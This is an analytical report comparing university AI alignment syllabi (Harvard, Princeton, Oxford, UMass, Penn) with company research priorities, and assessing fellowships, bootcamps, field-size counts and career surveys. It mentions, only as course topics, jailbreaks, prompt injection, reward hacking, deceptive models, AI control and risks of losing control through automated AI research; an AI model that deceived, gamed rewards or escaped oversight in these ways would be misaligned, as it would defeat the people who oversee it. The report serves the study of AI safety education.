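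UMass teaches many of the techniques that developers use to turn human behaviour into training signals. The course has 23 classes between the overview and the project presentations, and the first 16 deal mostly with imitation, reinforcement learning and ways of inferring people's goals. Three cover versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The course covers robots as well as language models, and leaves red teaming, deception and oversight to the last few weeks.

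Oxford planned to cover most of the practical topics in four mornings of lectures, with labs in the afternoons and guest speakers on the fifth day. The lecturer, Fazl Barez, moved quickly from the alignment problem to the methods companies use, then to interpretability and governance. Thursday's lab was a "policy practicum", which is unusual in a course that also has reinforcement learning exercises.

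Princeton's syllabus went furthest into AI's effects on society. Its suggested readings include a primer on US liability law, an article on Amazon and competition law, and a study of software that helps officials screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The last would fit easily in an AI ethics course. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, but this syllabus covers the two fields only a few weeks apart.

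### Harvard's second year

When Barak planned the first Harvard course, he wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he hoped to draw on aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. The 2025 schedule borrowed most clearly from software security. A year later, he had renamed the course "AI Alignment and Safety" and rearranged it, as the first six lectures show.

| Lecture | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
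| 1 | Introduction | Introduction |
| 2 | Modern language-model training | Cyber capabilities |
| 3 | Robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection, security | Modern language-model training and inference |
| 4 | Model specifications and compliance | Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories |
| 5 | Content policies | Economics of AI |
| 6 | Recursive self-improvement | Grading, reward hacking and alignment |

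Economics moved from ninth place to fifth, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help build better AI systems) from sixth to fourth. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, spoke in both years. His 2025 lecture was mainly about how people attack AI models. Judging by its title, his 2026 lecture was probably more about what the models can do to other people. The month after the 2026 lecture, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

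The speakers also changed. OpenAI's chief economist gave the economics lecture in 2025, while in 2026 Barak invited two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. The first six weeks no longer covered model specifications (documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave) or content policies, the subjects closest to a company's products. This is weak evidence of a change in the course's priorities, since the order of guest lectures depends partly on who is free, and either subject could come later in the term.

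### What company researchers teach and publish

Company researchers have described some of their priorities in these classrooms. In March 2025 Barak, who also works at OpenAI, spoke at Princeton University about deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. He wrote in his abstract that the method makes models harder to jailbreak while reducing needless refusals. He added that robustness improves when a model uses more computation on each answer, but had not improved with larger-scale pretraining.

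A company with a product needs this research because it has to write the rules, millions of users will test them, and a model that refuses too often will annoy customers. The same concerns shaped the lectures that company employees gave at Harvard in 2025. Two Anthropic employees taught the session on jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and securing a model's weights. A member of OpenAI's product policy team covered content moderation. None of the other six courses has a whole session on content policies or on protecting weights.

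Companies and courses have both taken up the question of how to restrict a model that its developers don't fully trust.

The syllabi differ most from the companies' priorities on AI that improves AI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, reports that OpenAI predicts it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate is several months to several years. He worries about a feedback loop in which better training methods give a company more and better automated researchers, which then find still better methods. He calls the evidence on such a loop very uncertain, but he now thinks the loop creates a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. Of the seven courses, only Harvard's has a full session on the subject. The Fields Institute gives it part of week 1, and the other five outlines don't list it.

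Professors may have trouble finding anything for students to do on the automation of AI research. For Harvard's 2025 session, Barak had only a tentative idea for an experiment to test how far success at a narrow task such as coding depends on broad skills. That would be useful, but it is far from observing the automation of AI researchers' work.

Published work is also an incomplete guide to what companies do. Transformer reported that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened limits on what their staff could publish around 2022. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Professors can only assign what companies release, so some of the difference between syllabi and company research may come from secrecy rather than professors' preferences.

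### Did courses follow Google DeepMind's change of direction?

Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was moving to "pragmatic" interpretability and pulling back from some of its mechanistic work. The pragmatic approach judges a method by whether it helps with a practical problem rather than by how completely it explains a network. This change is a convenient way to test whether universities lag behind companies.

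Princeton's interpretability session in February 2025, before DeepMind's pivot, had eight suggested readings on sparse autoencoders and others on activation patching and the circuits behind narrow tasks. If courses simply copied DeepMind, their 2026 syllabi should have far fewer readings on these topics.

Universities still teach interpretability. UMass held a class on mechanistic interpretability in April 2026, and Stanford started a full course on it that spring. The Fields Institute still teaches sparse autoencoders and superposition, but devotes the second of its two interpretability weeks to applications, such as steering a model's behaviour and monitoring its activations for signs of danger. That week is much closer to what DeepMind says it wants. Penn's course leaves interpretability out, but probably would have done so anyway because it is built around social choice and game theory.

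The result is ambiguous. The Fields course was new in 2026, so there is no earlier version to show that its teacher changed direction. The UMass class was held only about four months after the announcement, and its title doesn't indicate whether students learned to reverse-engineer a circuit or to question the whole approach. The syllabi show only that several universities kept teaching the subject after one leading company had scaled part of it back.

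Courses can add new company research quickly. OpenAI researchers published a paper on deliberative alignment in December 2024. It was the subject of a talk at Princeton in March 2025, required reading at Harvard in September and part of Oxford's syllabus in October. Barak was involved in two of those three, so the speed may be due as much to him as to the universities. Courses may be slower to drop company ideas, because it is easier to add a paper than to remove a topic for which someone has already written slides and exercises.

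A syllabus that changes more slowly than a company's research priorities isn't always at fault. Professors have to decide what students should understand, which is a different question from how DeepMind should use its own researchers. Someone who has never tried to reverse-engineer a small model will find it hard to judge whether DeepMind was right to give up on reverse-engineering large ones.

### Why the syllabi and the companies differ

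Academics often cite access to models as the reason. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. This is somewhat exaggerated, since some company employees reported having little more access than academics. But a university class can't follow a frontier model through training, when many of its undesirable behaviors would form.

Courses also have far less money for experiments than companies do. Harvard's $500 limit for a final project is enough for useful experiments on small models, but training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone. Donated tools can narrow the gap a little. According to UC San Diego's *Safety in Generative AI* (2025), access to Thinking Machines' tool helped make hands-on homework and student projects possible at scale. Students can use such a tool to fine-tune an existing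 model, but not to see how a new one develops.

Students also have little time for their projects. At Princeton, teams handed in a project proposal on 7 March and the final paper on 6 May. UMass Amherst asks for about half a conference paper's worth of work in the second half of a term. Oxford's doctoral students had until the Monday after the course to finish a 1,500-word report on one way alignment can fail. Projects this short suit questions that a student can answer with an existing model and dataset.

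Teachers also have to mark the results. Proofs and reproduced figures are fairly easy to check, but a student's test for deception that finds none is much harder to mark, because the model may be honest or the test may be bad. UMass has an extra problem, since students may use AI for everything except short in-class quizzes. These quizzes, worth 20% of the grade, are meant to show whether students learned the basics themselves.

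Theory avoids several of these difficulties. Proving a theorem about voting or the off switch doesn't require access to a company's model, and the theorem will still be true when the next model comes out, though its assumptions may fit that model less well. Theoretical work can also lead to an academic paper. The Fields Institute tells students to aim for a new contribution to the field by the end of the course, and presents the many open foundational questions as an opportunity for newcomers.

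These constraints help explain why university courses differ from company research, but the teachers better explain why the courses differ so much from one another. Penn and UMass taught alignment in the same year, and neither could train a frontier model, yet their courses have little in common beyond preference training and oversight. Aaron Roth, who teaches Penn's course, is a theorist known for work on learning and game theory. Scott Niekum at UMass has long worked on how robots learn from people. In a subject without an agreed curriculum, professors seem to start from the part they know best. That brings established ideas from economics and robotics into alignment, but it also means that a student's picture of the field depends heavily on who teaches it.

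### Company staff in the classroom

Harvard's 2025 schedule lists ten guest lecturers. Four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, two AI safety non-profits. None came from another university. Oxford had a more mixed group, with two of its four guest lecturers from Google DeepMind.

Part of the reason is that Barak found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, as he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. One reader was surprised, because many safety programmes attract speakers from across the field, and suggested emailing more strangers. The suggestion was fair, but someone planning 13 weeks of lectures will naturally start with colleagues.

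Barak had disclosed his job at OpenAI, but disclosure can't make up for an absent speaker. The student who complained that the course treated industry research as gospel wanted more opportunity to challenge the speakers, which knowing their employers would not have provided.

The reader who feared that such courses would play down self-improving AI expected them to focus instead on short-term harms that might embarrass the companies. Another reader of *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* replied that closeness to OpenAI isn't a problem in itself, provided the teacher explains that joining a leading AI company is controversial and that many reasonable people consider what these companies do highly irresponsible. That is a good test, and stricter than only requiring teachers to disclose their ties. Barak moved self-improvement to an earlier week in 2026, but we can't tell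 from a schedule whether he also told students why some people would refuse to work for his employer.

Speakers from AI companies sometimes criticise the industry. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, used a lecture in Harvard's Government department to criticise what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society. But speakers can probably criticise the industry's general outlook more easily than a decision by their own employer. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

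Princeton's course had a better way of testing company research. Each week, a student panel debated papers, with one presenter, two critics and two defenders. The critics had to say which experiments were missing, rather than just call the existing ones unconvincing. The rest of the class scored each paper before and after the debate to show whether the arguments had changed their minds. The format doesn't require a guest who disagrees with the companies, and a professor with close ties to one could readily adopt it.

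Universities' ties to AI companies go beyond individual courses. Until October 2026 the physicist Christopher Stubbs was senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to AI models including Anthropic's Claude. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he then joined the trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's board. The trust's job is to oversee the company, and outside academics are an obvious choice for that, though the timing invites suspicion. His appointment could make Anthropic more accountable, but it could also make Harvard less independent of the company.

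### Where graduates should go

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. A year earlier he had been a guest lecturer at Oxford, scheduled on the same day as two Google DeepMind researchers. He was addressing current employees, but his appeal is awkward for a course that treats a job at one of these labs as a natural next step. New graduates would need a good reason to join a lab if experienced safety researchers ought to leave it.

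A month earlier, Christiano had made the opposite choice and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee, even though he didn't think the company or the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He added that joining wasn't an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behaviour they can verify.

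His argument is much stronger for a board member than for a new graduate. Christiano's committee oversees how OpenAI manages risk, while a junior researcher may have little say in what the company releases. A graduate who joins a safety team might still do valuable work, or learn things useful later at a university or a regulator. But the case for joining then depends on the particular job, because the general argument that "someone responsible should be in the room" isn't enough.

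Money makes the choice harder, because the average computer science doctoral stipend in the United States is roughly a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. The choice also depends on the subject. Researchers can pursue Penn's theorems at almost any university, but those who want to study how a frontier model changes during training have few places to do it outside the companies Bengio wants people to leave.

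## Records of student groups, bootcamps and fellowships

People can also enter AI safety research without taking a course for credit. A common route goes from a student reading group to a bootcamp or part-time research project, and then to a full-time fellowship with a stipend. The organisations that run the larger programmes publish more about their participants than universities do, including how many applied and how many now work in the field. But they collect these figures themselves, and good figures help them attract applicants and donors.

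### From a first meeting to paid research

VAISI, the student group at the University of Virginia, holds an interest meeting with dinner provided, then takes applications for its introductory "fellowships" in AI safety and AI policy. These are for newcomers, so "fellowship" means something quite different here than at MATS.

MIT's student group, MAIA, runs an eight-week reading group in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) assigns no work outside the weekly meetings. After a self-paced introduction to machine learning, the summer 2026 topics were:

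1. trends in AI and forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI)
2. outer alignment, or what goes wrong when developers specify the wrong goal
3. inner alignment, or how a model can learn a different goal from the one specified
4. threat models, from power-seeking AI to bioterrorism
5. control and scalable oversight
6. interpretability and evaluations
7. governance and liability, including tort law and US export controls
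8. research and careers in AI safety

The group has no homework, so it is easy to fit around a degree, but students can't learn much interpretability in half a meeting. Student organisers can also change the material quickly. Week 6 included alignment auditing in the spring, and by summer MAIA had replaced it with topics such as whether models can detect that they are being tested.

Bootcamps expect some background. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps in several countries, wants applicants who have already taken a first step, such as an online course or events with a local university group, and who are aiming for a fellowship, a job or a project of their own. ARENA is more technical, and its applicants must pass a coding test and an interview. Participants spend up to five weeks in a London office, with a week each on neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations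 and a final project. Some alumni go on to MATS, according to ARENA.

SPAR offers a first experience of research by matching mentees with mentors for three-month projects, mostly done remotely. The projects take 5 to 20 hours a week, and SPAR reports that many successful mentees had never done research before. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, about 50% more than the round before (SPAR). One recent round took about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. Taking that many people is easier for a remote programme that pays no stipends.

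MATS is full-time, and its main programme ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026, in Berkeley, London or remotely. For the following winter, it offered a stipend of $19,200, a computing budget of $24,000, and free housing and food. Applicants write two long answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental work may also have to take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then interview applicants and rank the ones they want.

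Some people take these steps out of order or more than once. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth bootcamp, held in May and June 2026, had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that more than 10% of fellows did a second fellowship. Adding up the alumni of every programme would therefore count some people two or three times.

### Two curricula

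Many student groups built their reading lists on one of two curricula. AGI Safety Fundamentals began in 2021 with reading groups in Cambridge that grew into the non-profit BlueDot Impact. The AI researcher Richard Ngo compiled its readings. Intro to ML Safety followed in 2022, with recorded lectures by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

| Week | AGI Safety Fundamentals (late 2022) | Intro to ML Safety |
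|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Review of deep learning |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Safety engineering |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solution | Robustness |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Monitoring: anomalies and uncertainty |
| 5 | Breaking up tasks so people can supervise them | Monitoring: transparency and hidden behaviours |
| 6 | Interpretability | Control: honesty and machine ethics |
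| 7 | Agent foundations, governance and careers | Systemic safety, including cyberdefence |
| 8 | Projects | Existential risk |

Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* covers the reasons to worry about AGI in roughly the first half of the course and possible technical solutions in the second. Groups of four to six people met for an hour and a half each week, after about two hours of preparation. Participants needed some statistics and mathematical notation but no programming, and the course didn't teach any.

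Hendrycks begins with machine learning and then borrows from the study of industrial accidents. Students complete two coding assignments. His introduction mentions driverless cars that might misread a stop sign in a blizzard, but he too emphasizes long-term, high-consequence risks, and one of the reading options in week 2 is an essay on AI takeover. The full discussion of extinction comes in week 8. A student who thinks AGI is science fiction might well leave Ngo's course after the first meeting, but could get through most of Hendrycks's without having to decide whether AGI is realistic.

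The two courses also classify interpretability differently. Ngo gives it its own week among the solutions to misalignment, while Hendrycks treats it as one way to monitor a system, alongside detecting hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted. Hendrycks required his students to read a company paper on superposition and made older academic papers on saliency maps optional, so they could encounter both of the research traditions that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

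MAIA's reading group has a similar name to Ngo's course and covers topics in a similar order. Both start with AGI, move through misaligned goals and threat models to technical work, and finish with governance and careers. MAIA dropped the two hours of preparation and the week on agent foundations, and added AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is misaligned.

BlueDot Impact took the format well beyond Cambridge. It reports that 400 people took its first AI safety course in 2022, and that it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. More than 10,000 people have now taken its courses, although some of the courses were on biosecurity or AI governance. It has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

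### From these programmes into credit courses

Some of this material has reached universities. The Fields Institute suggests two readings for its graduate course on the mathematics of AI safety, both from outside the usual academic channels: the curriculum of the Iliad Intensive, a non-credit programme on the mathematics of alignment, and a textbook by Hendrycks. These suggestions show what the teacher found useful, but not necessarily what students read.

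In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former fellow reported that they had got more people at their university interested in alignment, and that their academic adviser would be teaching a course on safety the next semester. The fellow thought it possible that none of this would have happened without MATS. This is a single case, and the adviser might give a different account, but it is the most direct link in these records between a fellowship and a credit course.

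Free material is often not enough to get people through a curriculum. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a part-time programme that takes people through ARENA's curriculum in Saturday sessions. On average, participants put their chances of finishing the same curriculum alone at 42%, and nine of the 19 who answered put them at 30% or less. One ARENA participant credited the bootcamp less with faster learning than with the structure and motivation to do the work at all. A university course taken for credit can also provide structure and motivation, along with a grade.

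### Applications and places

| Programme | Round | Applications | Offers | Share offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2022 | 450 | 342 | 76% |
| ARENA | Summer 2026 | 571 | 30 | 5% |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 | 5% |

ARENA's report gives 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another. The higher figure would make the acceptance rate 6%. Demand has grown since the previous bootcamp, which had about 370 applications.

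Transformer reported in late 2025 that MATS applications had risen twentyfold, but gave no source. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, in summer 2024. The next four cohorts had 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210, so applications less than doubled in two years. The twentyfold rise could be right if only about 70 people applied in late 2022, which is conceivable because the programme was then less than a year old. In that case, most of the growth came before summer 2024.

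In the written summary of its analysis of applicants, MATS reports that the share with a bachelor's degree grew, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The table also shows the share with doctorates dropping from 28% to 8% in a single round. The categories for that round add up to only 75%, so missing answers or a reworded question may explain much of the drop.

### What participants did next

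The follow-up of the 2022 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals is the most informative, because the organisers had a record of what participants planned beforehand. When they accepted the 342 participants, they judged that 18 were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, after an alumni survey and a search of online profiles, they put the number at 123, or 36%.

That is an increase of 105, but 85 of those people had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had not, and the organisers believe that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. They may be right, though ChatGPT came out in the meantime and made many people reconsider their careers. The course may also have helped some of the 85 start sooner or get a better job.

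The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in all. That is roughly £1,400 for each new person in the field if all 105 are counted, or about £7,500 if only the 20 are. The organisers' own evidence better supports the second figure, which is still cheap compared with a fellowship. MATS's stipend and computing budget come to $43,200 per fellow, before housing, food and staff.

ARENA's figures are mostly self-ratings. Participants' average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 over the bootcamp, and in evaluations from 3.7 to 7.3. They estimated that learning everything alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. A test would be much better evidence of what they learned, and ARENA, which already gives applicants a coding test, could give a similar one at the end. Nine of the 26 participants chose interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum,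 but one questioned whether it should still get so much time now that companies' priorities have shifted.

Six of the 26 participants left ARENA's bootcamp with full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had their offers before it began. ARENA reports this and claims a direct role in only two other cases, people still in hiring processes that had started through the bootcamp or its office. ARENA also chooses participants partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety, which adds to the selection effect.

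MATS has published several figures for the share of its alumni who work on alignment. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing research independently. Only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) responded, so the true share could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the others were doing. MATS's call for its summer 2026 programme put the figure at about 80%, and its website now gives 75% for alumni from before 2026.

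MATS warns that the 123 people who answered a later survey, in 2025, are mostly engaged and successful alumni, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The job categories are also hard to interpret, because 94% of the most recent group are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. The categories must either overlap heavily or contain errors.

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which had been $4,800 a month in summer 2023. In the audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. That seems right about motivation, but people might also come unpaid because they couldn't get the mentors anywhere else, in which case the programme matters a great deal to them.

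The audit found weak reporting across the sector. Of its 17 programmes, two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, one published a full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin disclose that Yagudin was an alumnus of the camp, but they still acknowledge that people who seemed to make a leap into research might have done so without it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the camp had commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money. He added that MATS's main funder had investigated MATS in detail but never published the results, which means nobody else can check them.

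### How big is the field?

An estimate in 2022 put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents, 300 in technical work and 100 in areas such as policy and advocacy. A 2025 update by the same person came to about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. That is growth of roughly 40% a year:

*(1,100 / 400)^(1/3) ≈ 1.40*

On these figures, technical work grew by about 26% a year and non-technical work by about 71%. Some of the non-technical increase may come from a more thorough search. Organisations founded by 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 non-technical posts on the 2025 list, nearly three times the estimate for all non-technical posts in 2022. Those organisations have probably hired since then, but it would be surprising if they had all tripled in size.

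The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to search for organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the result is closer to a count of staff at known AI safety organisations than to a count of everyone doing the work. The list gives that centre 10 technical staff, but the researcher thought 18 was more accurate.

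This method easily misses university researchers. A professor who spends half the week on language models in general and half on alignment doesn't belong to an AI safety organisation, and may not call the work AI safety. The list has about 130 people in some 15 university groups, but nobody at Princeton, Toronto or Penn, all of which have taught alignment courses. Critics also noted that many Chinese groups were missing.

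Companies are also hard to count, because they seldom publish who works on what. The list gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff, OpenAI 15 and Anthropic 40. It puts all of Anthropic's under interpretability, although one MATS alumnus was about to join a different safety team there in 2024. Some other entries make the total too high. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people and then with 40, and some of the policy institutes spend much of their time on other subjects.

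Judging by MATS's own figures, the total seems too low. If 80% of its 446 fellows were working in AI safety by early 2026, about 357 people came from this one programme, equal to almost a third of the 2025 estimate. Three explanations are probably each partly true: MATS has had an extraordinary influence on a small field, the field is larger than the list, and MATS defines "working in AI safety" more loosely than the compiler does.

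The comparison is more worrying for 2026. Weronika Żurek, quoted in the audit, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes that year. A field of 1,100 growing at 40% a year adds about 440 posts, enough for roughly one in five of those people. Many will return to their degrees, and the undercount means there are more posts than this. Even so, programmes that grow this quickly will struggle to keep reporting that three-quarters of their alumni work in the field.

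### Comparing people on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters recommends using regression discontinuity to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The method relies on the two groups being nearly identical except for the offer. That is plausible here, since SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and the people it accepted "can be small".

MATS already has the kind of score this requires. For its summer 2026 cohort, a language model graded applicants for experimental work against a rubric, and MATS combined the grades:

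*score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

An applicant with grades of 80, 70 and 60 would score 73.5, and one with 79, 70 and 60 would score 73.0. If the cutoff for the final stage fell between those scores, one point from an AI grader would have decided which of the two advanced. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that about 600 people reached that stage.

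This line has a drawback, though, because crossing it only gives an applicant a chance of a place. Researchers would have to allow for that:

*effect of a place = difference in outcomes / difference in the chance of a place*

In a made-up example, 10% of the people just above the line eventually get a place and nobody below it does. Eighteen months later, 32% of those above and 30% of those below work in AI safety. The estimated effect of a place is then 2 / 0.10, or 20 percentage points, which is large. But with 100 people on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap runs from about −11 to +15. Dividing by 0.10 stretches the interval to about −108 to +148, which is too wide to be useful.

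The mentors' final rankings would work much better. On each mentor's list, the last person to get an offer and the first person on the waiting list are nearly alike except for the offer. If there were 100 such pairs, and 60% of those with offers ended up in the field compared with 40% of those on the waiting list, the confidence interval around the 20-point gap would run from about 6 to 34 points. MATS has about 100 mentors per cohort, but some share a list, so getting 100 pairs would probably take two cohorts. Mentors might also be good at judging which of the two people is stronger, which would bring back some of the selection effect.

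Reapplication complicates any such study. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Someone who just missed out in one round may get in the next time, so the study would partly compare getting a place now with getting one later. Researchers could handle this by grouping applicants by their first decision, even if they later got in, and tracking how soon each person found a job.

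None of the 17 programmes in the audit, which include MATS, ARENA, SPAR and BlueDot, has published such a comparison. ML4Good, which was not in the audit, responded by releasing its own impact assessment. The assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome but has no comparison group, which ML4Good said it would aim to include for its next cohort. MATS has worked extensively on its selection data. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* examines which fellows go on to publish, using a tracker that covers only fellows. To measure the programme's own contribution, MATS would have to track the applicants it rejected in the same way.

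Kidd's reasons for not admitting people at random were that mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, that the important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that MATS believes there may be only a few years left before AGI. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. Such a study wouldn't change admissions and could draw mostly on public career records, though the programme would need a proper legal basis for reusing the application data.

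A more serious objection came from someone who had worked on ML4Good's admissions. In their experience, the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the programme exists mainly for those three. A study of applicants near the admissions cutoff would leave them out. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is probably true of getting a job, but less obviously so of founding an organisation, where meeting the right collaborator at the right time can matter more than ability. The near-miss study would help a programme decide whether to take 70 people instead of 60, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the programme should exist.

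It would also not show whether somebody else would have done the job. If an AI safety team has one vacancy and several equally good candidates, a fellowship that helps one of them get it has changed that person's career without adding anyone to the field. None of the 17 programmes has published evidence on this either. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied.

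## Surveys and interviews: who entered the field and what they credit

Programme records show where people ended up, but seldom how they became interested in the field. In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had led them to that work. The 2023 respondents mostly named student groups, careers advice and favourite writers. But few alignment courses existed by then, and Open Philanthropy had funded many of the influences that respondents could name.

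### The 2023 survey

The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at organisations working on AI research, policy and field-building, and some promising newcomers. Bergal (2026) published the main results three years later in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post she wrote to persuade more people to take up field-building. Her team ran the survey and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

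Respondents listed the four influences they considered most important to their current careers. They answered in their own words, so an answer could be as general as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". The team sorted the answers into categories by hand. The table shows the most common categories, followed by three lower-ranked entries for training programmes.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of the 329 |
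|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (Bergal's label) | 22 | 7% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy itself | 14 | 4% |
| MLAB and REMIX, bootcamps run by Redwood Research | 7 | 2% |
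| SERI MATS, as MATS was then called | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Six authors and one blog on the full list received 106 mentions in total, more than the university groups did, although some people may have named several writers.

The 82 mentions of university groups include many effective altruism groups as well as AI safety reading groups. Bergal thinks that before 2023 far more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. The five mentions of the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course understate the influence of its curriculum, because student groups also taught it, and anyone who encountered it there would probably have credited the group.

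### Why no university course is on the list

No credit course appears in the published results, but this is weak evidence against courses because few respondents could have taken one. According to Bergal, the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Most courses with a known start date began in autumn 2023 or later.

Even a very effective early course could be missing from the list, where the least common entries have five mentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of the 329 had taken one of the early courses at Berkeley, Columbia or Stanford, and that it changed the careers of four. That would be a remarkable success rate, but four mentions would be too few to make the list. The team also counted all student groups as one category, which gave them an advantage.

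How often people mention an influence depends on how many people it reached as well as how strongly it affected them. Open Philanthropy reports that 155 of the 217 respondents in the 2020 survey had had some contact with a local or university group, far more people than a seminar with 20 places could reach.

The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people what had increased their positive impact beyond what was normal for their peers, and told them to leave out things like going to university if most of their peers had done the same. This might have excluded an excellent ordinary degree, though not an alignment course. Bergal describes the two surveys as similar, so the 2023 respondents may have had the same instruction.

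A degree can be useful even if the person who took it doesn't remember it as decisive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, studied computer science and machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, but when Bergal asked him what had mattered most, he talked about people he looked up to, personal grants and MATS.

### Credit is not the same as effect

Bergal reports that 60% of respondents named at least one organisation or programme that her team funded. Each person had four answers, so the team's grantees could have received a much smaller share of all answers. That share would be 15% if everyone in the 60% named one grantee and three other things, and the true figure is somewhere above that. In 2020, people gave 867 answers to a similar question, and Open Philanthropy judged that 45–50% were clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. The others included supportive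 families and open-minded temperaments.

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. An organisation that suggested respondents is likely to turn up in their answers. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind.

The 2020 survey was even more selective. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it was meant to help Open Philanthropy decide what to fund. Advisers recommended people whose careers they thought especially valuable. One test was whether the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field. Rose discloses that some advisers worked for organisations that the respondents then rated.

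Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed the survey, which took two or three hours and paid $200. With such a high response rate, the results represent the views of the invited group well, but they provide very little information about people who started down the same path and left. If a reading group put off ten students for every one it recruited, Open Philanthropy would have heard mostly from the recruits. This omission may matter, because respondents were more often negative about organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, than about the alternatives.

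Memory probably also favours striking events. One of the people Bergal interviewed credits his job partly to a conversation in a hot tub. He would find it much harder to recall any effect a good problem set had on him in his second year.

Even an accurate memory doesn't reveal what would have happened otherwise. The 2020 respondents had to consider whether something else could have had the same effect, but the published rankings are based on mentions and ratings. Adding up such credit can also mislead. If a student needed a reading group, a retreat and an internship to get a job, each could correctly be credited with the career, and a funder who added up the credit would count that student three times.

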